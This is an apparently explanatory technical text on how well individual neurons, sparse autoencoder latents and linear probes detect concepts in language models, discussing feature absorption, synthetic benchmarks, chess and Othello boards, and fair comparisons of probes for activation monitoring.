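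It can be difficult to judge what a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athletes, such as baseball or basketball players. They then computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the neurons responded to anything about a sport, including its players, but the "ice hockey player" neuron appeared to respond to Canada. All the negatives in the probe's dataset were other athletes, so a neuron for Canada would do well on that test if hockey players are more often Canadian than other athletes are.

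In the largest Pythia model, one neuron was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or on past participles in certain grammatical roles. As a classifier for "verb", it had high precision and low recall, as expected if its concept is narrower than "verb". A threshold that is too high gives the same result, so the researcher should look at the whole precision-recall curve before giving the neuron a narrower name. Labels can also cause low recall, for example when they mark every token of a passage as positive.

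A concept can also be divided among several neurons, each of which has low recall or low precision for it. If a network has one neuron for each sport, each has low recall for "athlete", but a rule that accepts a token when any of them is active will find most athletes. "Living female soccer player" could instead depend on three neurons, one for each part of the description. Each would have high recall and low precision for the full concept, so the rule would have to require all three to be active. Polysemantic neurons that jointly encode a concept can have similar precision and recall. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a poor result with one neuron and a good one with several is consistent with any of these arrangements. Checking which neurons are active on the same examples can help identify the case of separate sports, because a baseball player would usually activate only the baseball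 neuron.

### Changing a neuron to see what it does

A neuron's activation can predict a label without affecting the network's output. To test for an effect, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes.

Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while their model generated reviews. The reviews became mostly positive or mostly negative, although the negative ones still contained some favourable sentences. The unit therefore influences the sentiment of the output and also reflects the sentiment of the input. This is stronger evidence for the name "sentiment neuron" than the unit's accuracy on IMDB, because a unit that tracked a by-product of sentiment, such as the length of a complaint, probably would not have this effect.

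For natural languages, Gurnee and colleagues tested one neuron at a time. Their French neuron was active almost only on tokens in French text, and the exceptions were mainly French names and other words closely tied to France. They set the neuron to zero for every token and measured the loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less well. This raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but removing one neuron from the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%. The loss on text in other languages barely changed.

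An 8% rise from removing one of about 12,000 neurons is a large effect, and the fact that it occurs only in French supports the label. The 0.2% rise in the larger model probably means that many other neurons carry the same information or do related work. It is weak evidence of how well the neuron detects French, since removing even a perfect detector can leave the output unchanged if the network has enough duplicates. Removing neurons linked to a person's gender or occupation likewise had very little effect on the model's ability to state those facts.

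Wang and colleagues added random noise to the activations of RoBERTa's highest-ranked skill neurons together, and accuracy fell much further than when they disturbed random neurons. In judging the sentiment of tweets, accuracy fell more when they disturbed the top neurons for two other sentiment tasks than when they disturbed those for unrelated tasks. The ranking therefore picks out neurons that matter for sentiment in general. Because the noise affected whole groups, the experiment doesn't establish that the top neuron, with its accuracy near 92%, matters by itself.

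### Do concepts occupy separate ranges of activation?

All the searches above use a single threshold per neuron. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that a neuron can respond to several concepts, each in its own range of activations. Their "neurons" are the entries of the vector that a layer passes on for a token, not feed-forward neurons. For each unit and concept, they compute the mean activation $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and assign the concept the range from $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ to $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. If the activations are normally distributed, this range covers 98.8% of the concept's examples.

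If concepts occupied separate ranges of a unit's activation, a single threshold would fail for some of them. Suppose that three equally common topics have mean activations of 0, 2 and 4 in one unit, each with a standard deviation of 1. For the middle topic, the unit's AUROC is 0.5, because the other two topics lie on either side. Accepting only activations between 1 and 3 gives 68% recall and a false positive rate of 16%. A single threshold is enough for the highest or lowest topic. To detect the middle topic, a researcher could also choose another unit in which that topic is at one end.

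How often this matters depends on how well the concepts are separated. Haider and colleagues measured how much the activations of each pair of concepts overlap, using three datasets with labels for article categories, news topics and emotions.

| Model | Dataset | Pairs with under 25% overlap | Pairs with over 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Article categories | 86% | 4% |
| BERT | News topics | 52% | 13% |
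| BERT | Emotions | 56% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | Article categories | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | News topics | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Article categories | 27% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | News topics | 18% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | 4% | 42% |

BERT and GPT-2 are older models and were fine-tuned on the labels. Llama, the newest of the three, was not fine-tuned and only saw a few examples in its prompt. Its activations for different concepts overlap much more, which hardly fits the paper's description of "minimal overlap". If overlap means the area shared by two normal curves with equal spread, an overlap above 75% means that the unit separates the two concepts with an AUROC below 0.68, so no rule with one or two thresholds on its activation can distinguish them well.

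Where the activation is recorded also makes the classes easier to separate. In GPT-2 and Llama, Haider and colleagues recorded it when the model was about to output the label, and most of their tests used the next-to-last layer. A unit there may reflect the answer the model is about to give. Its activations could look quite different when the model processes ordinary text without being asked for a label.

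Ranges of $\pm 2.5\sigma$ are also too wide to work as classifiers unless the concepts are very far apart. The next table compares these ranges with a single threshold midway between two concepts whose activations have equal spread. The ranges have 98.8% recall in every row.

| Distance between means | False positive rate of the range | Recall of the threshold | False positive rate of the threshold |
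|---|---|---|---|
| $1\sigma$ | 93% | 69% | 31% |
| $2\sigma$ | 69% | 84% | 16% |
| $3\sigma$ | 31% | 93% | 7% |
| $5\sigma$ | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

Haider and colleagues designed the ranges mainly to erase one concept from a model while preserving others, and their main experiments test this. In the chosen layer, they zeroed the activations of 30% of units in Llama and 50% in the other models, either always or only when an activation fell within the target concept's range. On news topics, both methods lowered Llama's accuracy on the target topic by 93 points or slightly more. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points when they zeroed whole units and by 48 points when they zeroed only the range. In GPT-2, the corresponding losses were 16 and 6 points.

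The smaller losses are useful for editing a model, but a loss of 48 points on the other topics means many of their activations lay inside the target's ranges. Some of the improvement would appear even if the ranges had nothing to do with concepts, because zeroing some of a unit's activations is a smaller change than zeroing all of them. Zeroing the same number of activations in randomly chosen ranges would show how much of the improvement comes from the concepts.

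## Tests of sparse autoencoder latents against known features

A latent for French may be inactive on a French token because the autoencoder failed to capture the network's representation of French there, or because the label "French" covers things that the network represents separately. Either problem lowers recall on labelled text, so low recall alone doesn't distinguish them. Researchers can narrow down the cause when they know the right answer independently, for instance from the characters of a script, the spelling of a word, the pieces on a game board or the program that generated the data.

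### A latent for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023 on a latent that responded to Arabic script. They chose the concept partly because a program can recognise it. The program gives each token a score based on a string $s$ of text that ends at that token:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

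The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The program sets $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if all the characters in $s$ come from the Unicode blocks for Arabic script, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. When a token is only a fragment of a character, the program uses the share of the fragment's occurrences that are in Arabic script. It tries strings of different lengths and keeps the highest score. Arabic script makes up about 0.13% of the training tokens, so the score is about 6.6 for most Arabic tokens and about −16 for most others, which is close to a yes-or-no label.

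Of the tokens on which the latent was active, 81% were Arabic. This precision rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% at activations above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the prevalence of Arabic tokens, so a weak activation is evidence for Arabic, although most weakly activating tokens are not Arabic. Some of the false alarms may be the program's mistakes, since it counts punctuation in an Arabic sentence as non-Arabic.

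The published figures also limit how many Arabic tokens the latent can miss. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's label. If a score is never negative, its squared correlation with a yes-or-no label can't exceed the share of positives with a nonzero score. The latent's recall is therefore at least 55%, so it misses at most 45% of Arabic tokens. An on-or-off unit with the same precision and correlation would miss 32%.

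The main Arabic latent's misses follow a pattern. In a random sample of text, the latent was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second Arabic latent was active in exactly those places. The model splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the main latent is active only on the second token, while a third latent is active on the first.

This split fits both explanations. Different words follow an article than follow other Arabic tokens, so the network may well represent articles separately. But the autoencoder might also have created the gap. Bricken and colleagues found a very similar latent in a second network, trained from different random starting weights, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91. That makes an accident of one training run unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the method, because they trained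 both autoencoders the same way.

### When the program's label is wrong

For two other concepts, the label caused much of the disagreement. The program that labels DNA accepts only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The DNA latent's correlation with this label was 0.8, and Bricken and colleagues read a sample of the tokens where the two disagreed. In all but two cases, the latent was active on genuine DNA that the program had rejected, for example because of a space in "TGG AGT". Counting these cases as false alarms would understate the latent's precision.

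The program for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits, is too broad because it also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. The correlation for the main base64 latent was only 0.38, and Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to the program.

Base64 is also the best example of a network category with no everyday name. In an autoencoder with 512 latents, a single latent was active on all base64 tokens. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. The split between letters and digits makes sense given how the model divides text into tokens. Two neighbouring digits would be merged into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The distinction therefore helps to predict the next token, and the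 digit latent does support digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does. A researcher who tested the letter latent against the label "base64" would record many misses, even though the latent matches a distinction that is useful to the network.

### The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of a word, a concept with unambiguous labels. They used Google's language model Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for it. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the latent whose input weights were closest in direction to the probe. For the letter S in one early layer, this was latent 6510, which had an F1 of 0.81.

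Latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly, and the model can spell it. Chanin and colleagues traced the missing information in four steps:

1. They checked which other latents were active on "short" and found latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, such as "SHORT".
2. They compared latent 1085's output direction with the S probe. The cosine similarity was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 has about five times the activation, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.
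3. They asked the model for the word's first letter and set latents to zero to see how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect.
4. They removed the S component from latent 1085's direction and repeated the test. The effect disappeared.

The information that "short" starts with S therefore passes through the S component of latent 1085. Chanin and colleagues use the term feature absorption for cases where a latent for a specific concept takes over part of a general one, and the general latent is inactive wherever the specific one is active. The evidence here suggests that the general latent missed "short" because of the autoencoder, since the label is certainly right, the S direction is present on the word, and the model uses it.

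A list of the texts with the highest activations can't reveal absorption. For latent 6510, the list would show S words but leave out "short", because the latent's activation on that word is zero. A random sample of the latent's active tokens would leave it out for the same reason. Researchers can find the gap only by testing the latent on a set of S words that they collected without looking at its activations. The set needs many different words, since the latent may be active on every occurrence of one word and on none of another.

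Absorption is more harmful than another kind of splitting, seen in a different autoencoder, where one latent responded to words starting with a lower-case "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". A person can easily find both latents and classify a token as starting with the letter if either is active. With absorption, the missing cases may be spread over many latents that each respond to a single word and appear unrelated to spelling.

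To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first set aside this harmless splitting. They added latents to a small probe for each letter and treated a latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. Then they took tokens that the full linear probe classified correctly but on which all the letter's latents were inactive. They counted a token as absorbed if one of the remaining latents had a clearly larger effect on the spelling than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including some for two other language models, and was more frequent in autoencoders with more latents or fewer active ones. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out words for which several latents share the S direction and words on which the main latent is weakly active. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B,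 because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

The usual training penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' activations, and absorption makes that sum smaller. Let $f_1$ be the network's direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ its direction for whatever else is particular to "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The network's vector is $f_1 + f_2$ for "short" and $f_1$ for any other S word. Chanin and colleagues describe the degree of absorption with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The S latent's input weights are $f_1 - \delta f_2$, so $f_2$ partly or fully switches it off. The "short" latent makes up for the loss by adding $f_2 + \delta f_1$ to the output instead of $f_2$ alone.

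| Input | S latent | "Short" latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another S word | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Short", no absorption ($\delta = 0$) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Short", half absorption ($\delta = 0.5$) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "Short", full absorption ($\delta = 1$) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output for "short" is $(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1)$, which equals $f_1 + f_2$ for every $\delta$. The reconstruction is always perfect, so only the penalty distinguishes the solutions. If $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs that are "short" and $p_{10}$ the share that are other S words, the average sum is

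$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so full absorption has the lowest penalty.

In the proof, the output direction of the "short" latent grows longer as $\delta$ rises, which many autoencoders do not allow. If its length must stay at 1, the latent's activation must rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead. Absorption still reduces the sum for "short", but from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1. The argument applies to any pair of concepts in which the specific one never occurs without the general one, such as spaniels and dogs.

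Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. In a second test, the second direction could occur only together with the first. The first was present in 25% of inputs and the second in 5%, and the latent for the first switched off whenever the second was present. As a classifier for the first direction, that latent would have perfect precision but only 80% recall, because it would miss every input that contained both.

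In a further test, the strength of the first direction varied across inputs, and absorption was often partial. The first latent activated at 1.00 when its direction occurred alone, at 0.22 when both directions were present at full strength, and at zero when the first direction was at 0.75. When absorption is partial, a threshold of zero can find positives that a threshold at half the maximum would miss.

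### Synthetic data with thousands of known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scaled up this approach to a benchmark with 16,384 known directions, called features. A program generates each activation vector by choosing which features are present and adding their directions with random strengths. The vectors have only 768 entries, so the directions overlap. Features differ in how often they occur, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form trees in which a feature can be present only if its more general parent is. Each vector contains 34 features on average.

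Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million vectors. They matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction, counted any activation above zero as a positive call, and averaged F1 over the latents. The best average was about 0.88. A latent with that F1 misses 12% of positives if its precision and recall are equal. Linear probes trained on the same kind of vectors reached an average F1 of 0.974, with 98.0% precision and 96.8% recall. Their mean AUROC was 0.9999, but F1 can be noticeably lower than AUROC when features are rare.

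The comparison is imperfect. The probes' average covers the 4,096 most common features, while the latents' average covers only the features they match, so a feature without a matching latent doesn't lower it. Each probe also learned its own threshold from labels, but the latents all had a threshold of zero. Fitting a threshold to each latent might remove some false alarms and narrow the gap.

Human categories can't explain these errors, because each label records whether the program added the feature. The probes also scored high, so a linear classifier could read the information. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of autoencoders. The conclusion is convincing for this data, but the autoencoders had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which encourages latents that mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the small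 size because they expect real language models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

The benchmark can't show what share of the misses in a real network has the same cause. Its data represents every concept as a straight direction, which is the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, but a real network may also represent concepts in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present it as a minimum test, reasoning that an autoencoder that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to succeed under worse ones.

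Autoencoders that reconstructed the vectors well could still have latents that were poor classifiers. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active latents one at a time, reconstructed the vectors best but had poor F1 scores. When the directions overlapped more, these autoencoders' reconstruction improved while their F1 fell. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best F1 but reconstructed the vectors relatively poorly. Their training requires the first few latents to reconstruct the vector without the rest, which favours separate latents for general concepts.

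### More active latents, more recall and less precision

L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Researchers control it during training by adjusting the strength of the sparsity penalty or by fixing the number directly. In SynthSAEBench, autoencoders with a higher L0 had higher recall and lower precision.

Simple counting explains part of this. Suppose an autoencoder has latents for 25 of the features in an average input. If only 15 latents can be active, at least 10 of the 25 features go undetected, so recall over all latents together can't exceed 60%. If 45 are active, at least 20 of them are wrong, so precision can't exceed 56%.

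Chanin and colleagues saw the same trade-off for first letters in Gemma-2-2B. Latents from autoencoders with a low L0 tended to be precise but miss many words, while those from autoencoders with a high L0 had high recall but many false alarms. They found the highest average F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, but they warn against treating these values as optimal because the results differed by letter. No autoencoder matched the probes at any L0. Benchmarks on other real text also compare latents with probes.

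L0 and the threshold both trade precision for recall, but a researcher can change only the threshold after training. Raising the threshold can remove false positives from a latent with high recall. A latent with low recall often has an activation of exactly zero on the positives it misses, so lowering the threshold can't usefully recover them. When someone else has already trained autoencoders with different values of L0, as with Gemma Scope, it is therefore worth testing latents from several of them before choosing a threshold.

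### Chess and Othello boards

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used real networks for which a program can compute the labels. These were two small language models from earlier studies, one trained only on the moves of 16 million human chess games and the other only on the moves of 20 million random Othello games. Neither model was shown the board, but linear probes can read its state from both models' activations. Each concept is a statement such as "there is a white knight on f3", whose truth is known for certain. Chess has 768 of these, for 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares, and Othello has 128.

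They set each latent's threshold at a fraction $t$ of its maximum activation and tried $t$ from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. For each concept they took the F1 of the best latent, then averaged over concepts to get a score they call coverage. The best $t$ was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2, so counting weaker activations as positives usually helped more than it hurt.

A second measure combines latents. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find, for each concept, all the latents with a precision of at least 95%. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a piece was on a square if any of that concept's latents was active, and computed F1 for the whole board.

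| Classifier | Chess, coverage | Chess, whole board | Othello, coverage | Othello, whole board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents from an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Latents from the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The coverage figures for the two games have very different baselines. In an average Othello position, about half the squares are filled, so a given square holds a disc of a given colour roughly a quarter of the time, and always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 0.4. The Othello latents' coverage of 0.52 is not far above that. In chess, a given piece is on a given square only about 3% of the time on average, and always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 0.06, so the chess latents' coverage of 0.48 is much stronger evidence of specialised latents.

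The difference between coverage and the whole-board score suggests that much of the information a single latent misses is still in the autoencoder. Suppose that ten latents each respond to a knight on f3 in a different set of positions, with 97% precision and 10% recall. The best single latent has an F1 of 0.18, but together they could find every knight on f3. The chess results fit this pattern, since precise latents that are poor detectors on their own can together recover most of the board.

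Either absorption or a mismatch with human categories could produce this result. Some chess latents are evidence for a mismatch because they follow ideas that aren't tied to particular squares. One was active when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board, and another when a move answered a check by creating a pin. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of concepts reflects what researchers expected to find. A latent for a useful idea outside the list adds nothing to coverage, however well it detects that idea.

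The probes' scores of 0.98 and 0.99 limit this explanation. They show that a linear classifier can find a direction in the network for each human label, so the network does not lack the category "knight on f3". Chanin and colleagues also cite Neel Nanda's finding that he could edit these directions in the Othello model, which suggests that the model uses them. The probes also did better than the combined latents, so the autoencoders had either lost some information about the board or divided it in a way that the 95% precision rule could not recover.

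### Broad topics in a large model

No simple program can decide whether a text is about brain science, so Anthropic researchers used a language model as the judge in a 2024 update in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They measured the recall, which they call sensitivity, of latents that an earlier Anthropic study, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had highlighted in Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each from 0 to 10 for relevance to each concept. The researchers counted a latent as active on a snippet if it was active on any token. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test, which left brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions.

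The highlighted latents were inactive on most of the snippets that contained their concept, even those with high ratings. For example, the brain-science latent did not activate on a passage Claude had rated 10, about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. This is a poor result on an easy test, since a latent only had to activate on one of a snippet's 128 tokens to count as active.

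Many other latents in the same autoencoder were active on more of the relevant snippets, but chance activations raise the share of snippets on which a latent is active, as they raise any maximum over a passage. A latent active on a random 1% of tokens would respond to 72% of the snippets. The most sensitive latent for brain science responded to descriptions of experiments on people, a related but different topic. For tourist attractions, a latent for the history of such places was active in every snippet rated at least 9, but not in all lower-rated ones.

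Some of the gaps had an explanation like the one for Arabic script. A latent that was active near the word "brain" often covered places where the main brain-science latent was inactive. The 50 most responsive latents for each topic also fell into groups that were active on different kinds of snippet. This suggests that the network represents several narrower topics where people see one. The label "transit infrastructure", for example, is loose enough to cover several topics, since Claude applied it to an online discussion of tunnelling methods.

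However, the researchers could not find a set of interpretable latents that accounted for all the clear examples. They think the autoencoder may fail to capture part of what the model represents, which they call "dark matter". Ratings and activations alone can't distinguish this from a mismatch between the labels and the model's categories, because nobody knows independently how Claude 3 Sonnet divides up these topics. The method used for "short" could help. A researcher could train a linear probe on the rated snippets and apply it to new ones on which the main latent is inactive. If the probe still detects the topic there, and removing its direction changes the model's output in the expected way, the network represents the broad topic and the latent has missed it. If the probe fails on the same snippets as the latent, the label probably covers several things that the network represents separately.

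## Comparing one unit with linear probes

Linear probes scored higher than single latents on chess boards, first letters and synthetic data. This gap can mean the latents are poor detectors, but it can also appear because the probe had more labels, a better layer or a threshold fitted to the data. A fair comparison has to give both classifiers the same labels, the same choice of layers and the same method of setting the threshold.

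### What a fair comparison holds equal

The unit and the probe should have:

- The same labels. A search that uses 200 labelled texts to pick one of 16,000 latents has used 200 labels, even though it trained nothing.
- The same choice of layers. Comparing the best neuron from 32 layers with a probe on one fixed layer favours the neuron.
- The same tokens, combined by the same pooling rule.
- The same procedure for setting the threshold. If labels set the probe's threshold while the latent's stays at zero, their F1 scores partly compare the thresholds.
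- Similar effort in tuning. A researcher who tries six autoencoders should also try several strengths of regularisation, the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small.

### A neuron is a probe with one weight

A neuron is equivalent to a linear probe on its own layer with one weight of 1 or −1 and all the others 0. The best possible linear probe therefore does at least as well as the best neuron on the training examples, whatever the metric. A trained probe may still do slightly worse than the best neuron, because training minimises a loss such as cross-entropy instead of maximising F1 or AUROC.

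The same is true of most sparse autoencoder latents. Before the ReLU, a latent is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant, so for any threshold of zero or more, some linear probe accepts exactly the same tokens. TopK latents are an exception, because whether one is active depends on the others.

A linear probe with 768 weights and a constant can almost always fit any labelling of 769 examples without error, even a random one, so a good fit to the training data is little evidence that the probe will work on new data. On new data, the errors in all those weights add up, and a single good neuron can do better.

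Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons whose activations are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. One neuron's mean activation is 2 higher on French text than on other text. The other 999 each have a mean difference of about 0.07, which is too small to notice in any one of them. The ideal weighting of all 1,000 separates the classes by 3 standard deviations, compared with 2 for the first neuron alone. A researcher estimates the weights by subtracting each neuron's average activation on other text from its average on French text. The table gives the AUROC on new text.

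| Labelled examples per class | Estimated weights on all neurons | The one good neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The estimated weights start to outperform the neuron at about 180 examples per class. But the right-hand column applies only if the researcher already knows which neuron to use. With ten examples per class, the best of the other 999 neurons would typically have an AUROC of about 0.90 on those examples by chance, so a search for the best neuron would often pick the wrong one.

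### The best of 16,000 useless units

If a unit's activations are unrelated to the label and never tie, its AUROC on $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the AUROC of a useless unit has a standard deviation of 0.041. The highest of 16,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about four standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16,000 useless units has an AUROC of about 0.66. The table shows how this depends on the number of labels and the number of units.

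| Positives and negatives, each | Best of 16,000 useless units | Best of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Real units are correlated, so 16,000 of them offer fewer independent chances. Exact zeros also shrink the effect. If each useless unit is either on or off, and is on for 5% of the examples, the best of 16,000 scores only about 0.57. Allowing the search to flip a unit's sign raises the score from 0.66 to 0.67.

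Picking the best of many units inflates its measured score even when the units are useful. If 100 independent units all have a true AUROC of 0.80, the best of them will typically score about 0.88 on 100 positives and 100 negatives. On new examples its score will fall back to about 0.80, and a reader might wrongly attribute the drop to a change in the data.

The remedy is to choose the unit, its sign and its threshold on one set of examples and measure its performance on another. The probe needs the same split, with its regularisation chosen on the first set. Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels is also useful, because the best score it finds shows how high a score chance can produce, given these units' zero activations and their correlations with each other.

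### Which baselines to include

A score for one unit means little without several others beside it:

- Calling every example positive gives the baseline F1 and average precision at the test set's prevalence.
- A unit picked at random shows how much of the score any unit would get, for instance because positive texts are longer.
- The difference of class means, used in the example above, scores an input by the dot product $(\bar a_1 - \bar a_0) \cdot a$, where $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the average activation vectors of the positives and negatives. It needs labels but no tuning.
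- A regularised linear probe shows roughly how much a linear classifier can get from the layer with the labels available.

For text, it is worth also comparing the unit with a classifier that only counts words. If that classifier performs as well as the unit, the test results don't show that reading the network was necessary.

### Many latents against raw activations

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported results that favoured latents. They trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons, using either the latents of a sparse autoencoder or the model's raw activations as input. On prompts they had translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, the latent classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the classifier trained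 on raw activations.

They present the work as preliminary, and the result depends on several choices. Biology texts made up 90% of the data for the autoencoder behind the 0.96, which gave it an advantage over the raw-activation classifier, although those texts needed no labels. On the synthetic test sets, the latent classifier beat the raw-activation classifier only when it used each latent's maximum over the prompt. On a dataset they call "human", using the last token worked better, and in the larger of their two models the raw activations did slightly better than the latents.

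Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mostly using Google's Gemma-2-9B. For the latent probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and tried ten settings of each.

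To imitate how a practitioner would choose a method, the researchers picked the one with the best validation AUROC for each dataset and recorded its test AUROC. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the latent probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they picked a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. Adding methods makes it more likely that a worse one gets the best validation score by chance, as also happens in a search through units.

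The latent probes did not help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. A latent probe did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations when the training data contained wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer where the baselines worked best, which favours the baselines, but they chose the autoencoder settings partly by test scores, which favours the latents.

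Pooling explains much of the disagreement with Anthropic's result. Latent probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the latent probes could use each latent's maximum over the text but the baselines still used only the last token. Bricken and colleagues also applied the maximum to their baseline, but they took it separately for each entry of the activation vector, as in Agarwal's benchmark of pooling rules. Their baseline therefore cannot reproduce even one latent's maximum.

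Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a probe that learns which tokens to read. For token vectors $x_t$, it computes

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}}$$

where training sets both $q$ and $v$. If $q$ is zero, every token has equal weight and $s$ is the mean token score. If $q$ is a large multiple of $v$, nearly all the weight falls on the token with the highest score, and $s$ is close to the maximum. This probe can therefore come close to a latent's maximum, just as an ordinary probe can match a latent on one token. Once both sides could choose between the last token and pooling, the latent probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

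These percentages rest on few datasets. The pooled experiments used a random sample of 60, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% would then be a difference of five datasets, and the final result would beat the last-token result by only three. The direction makes sense given how the probes work, but the exact rates could easily differ in another sample.

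Tillman and Mossing (2025), working at OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion about latents in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Their most accurate approach was to ask the model about the passage and then probe its activations. When this requires too much extra computation, they recommend probing an autoencoder's latents rather than raw activations.

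Their latent probes typically combined the maximum values of about 1,000 latents across tokens. These came from an autoencoder with 512,000 latents, trained on 136 billion tokens and tuned on another 7.7 billion. The raw-activation probes used either the last token or the maximum of each vector entry across tokens, so the comparison has the same weakness as Anthropic's. It is good evidence that latent probes can beat these two simple kinds of probe in a large deployed model, but it doesn't show that they beat a probe that learns its own pooling.

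### Picking one latent with labels

All of those probes combined many latents. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested latents one at a time, on 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma-2 models. They took the concepts from automatic descriptions of latents in public autoencoders. For each concept, a language model wrote texts containing it, and each method had to separate these from texts without it. The training set had 72 positives and 72 negatives, and the test set had about half as many.

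They tried two ways of choosing the latent. One was to trust the description and use the latent it belonged to. The other was to compute every latent's AUROC on the training texts and use the latent with the highest.

| Detector | AUROC, Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Average over four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Latent with the matching description | 0.755 | 0.695 |
| Latent picked with labels | 0.911 | 0.917 |
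| Word counts | 0.931 | 0.914 |
| Asking a language model | 0.921 | 0.929 |
| Linear probe | 0.946 | 0.940 |
| Difference of class means | 0.946 | 0.942 |

Using labels to pick the latent closes about 90% of the average gap between the described latent and the probe. The best of 16,000 useless units would reach about 0.69 by chance on 144 training texts, but the scores in the table come from separate texts, so luck in the search doesn't explain the improvement. The described latent was often the wrong one to use, and Wu and colleagues attribute part of its poor result to the automatic descriptions.

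The remaining gap can matter for a detector, although it looks small. If the scores within each class are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.917 corresponds to a recall of 36% at a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.940 to 45%. The choice of latent would then reduce detections by a fifth.

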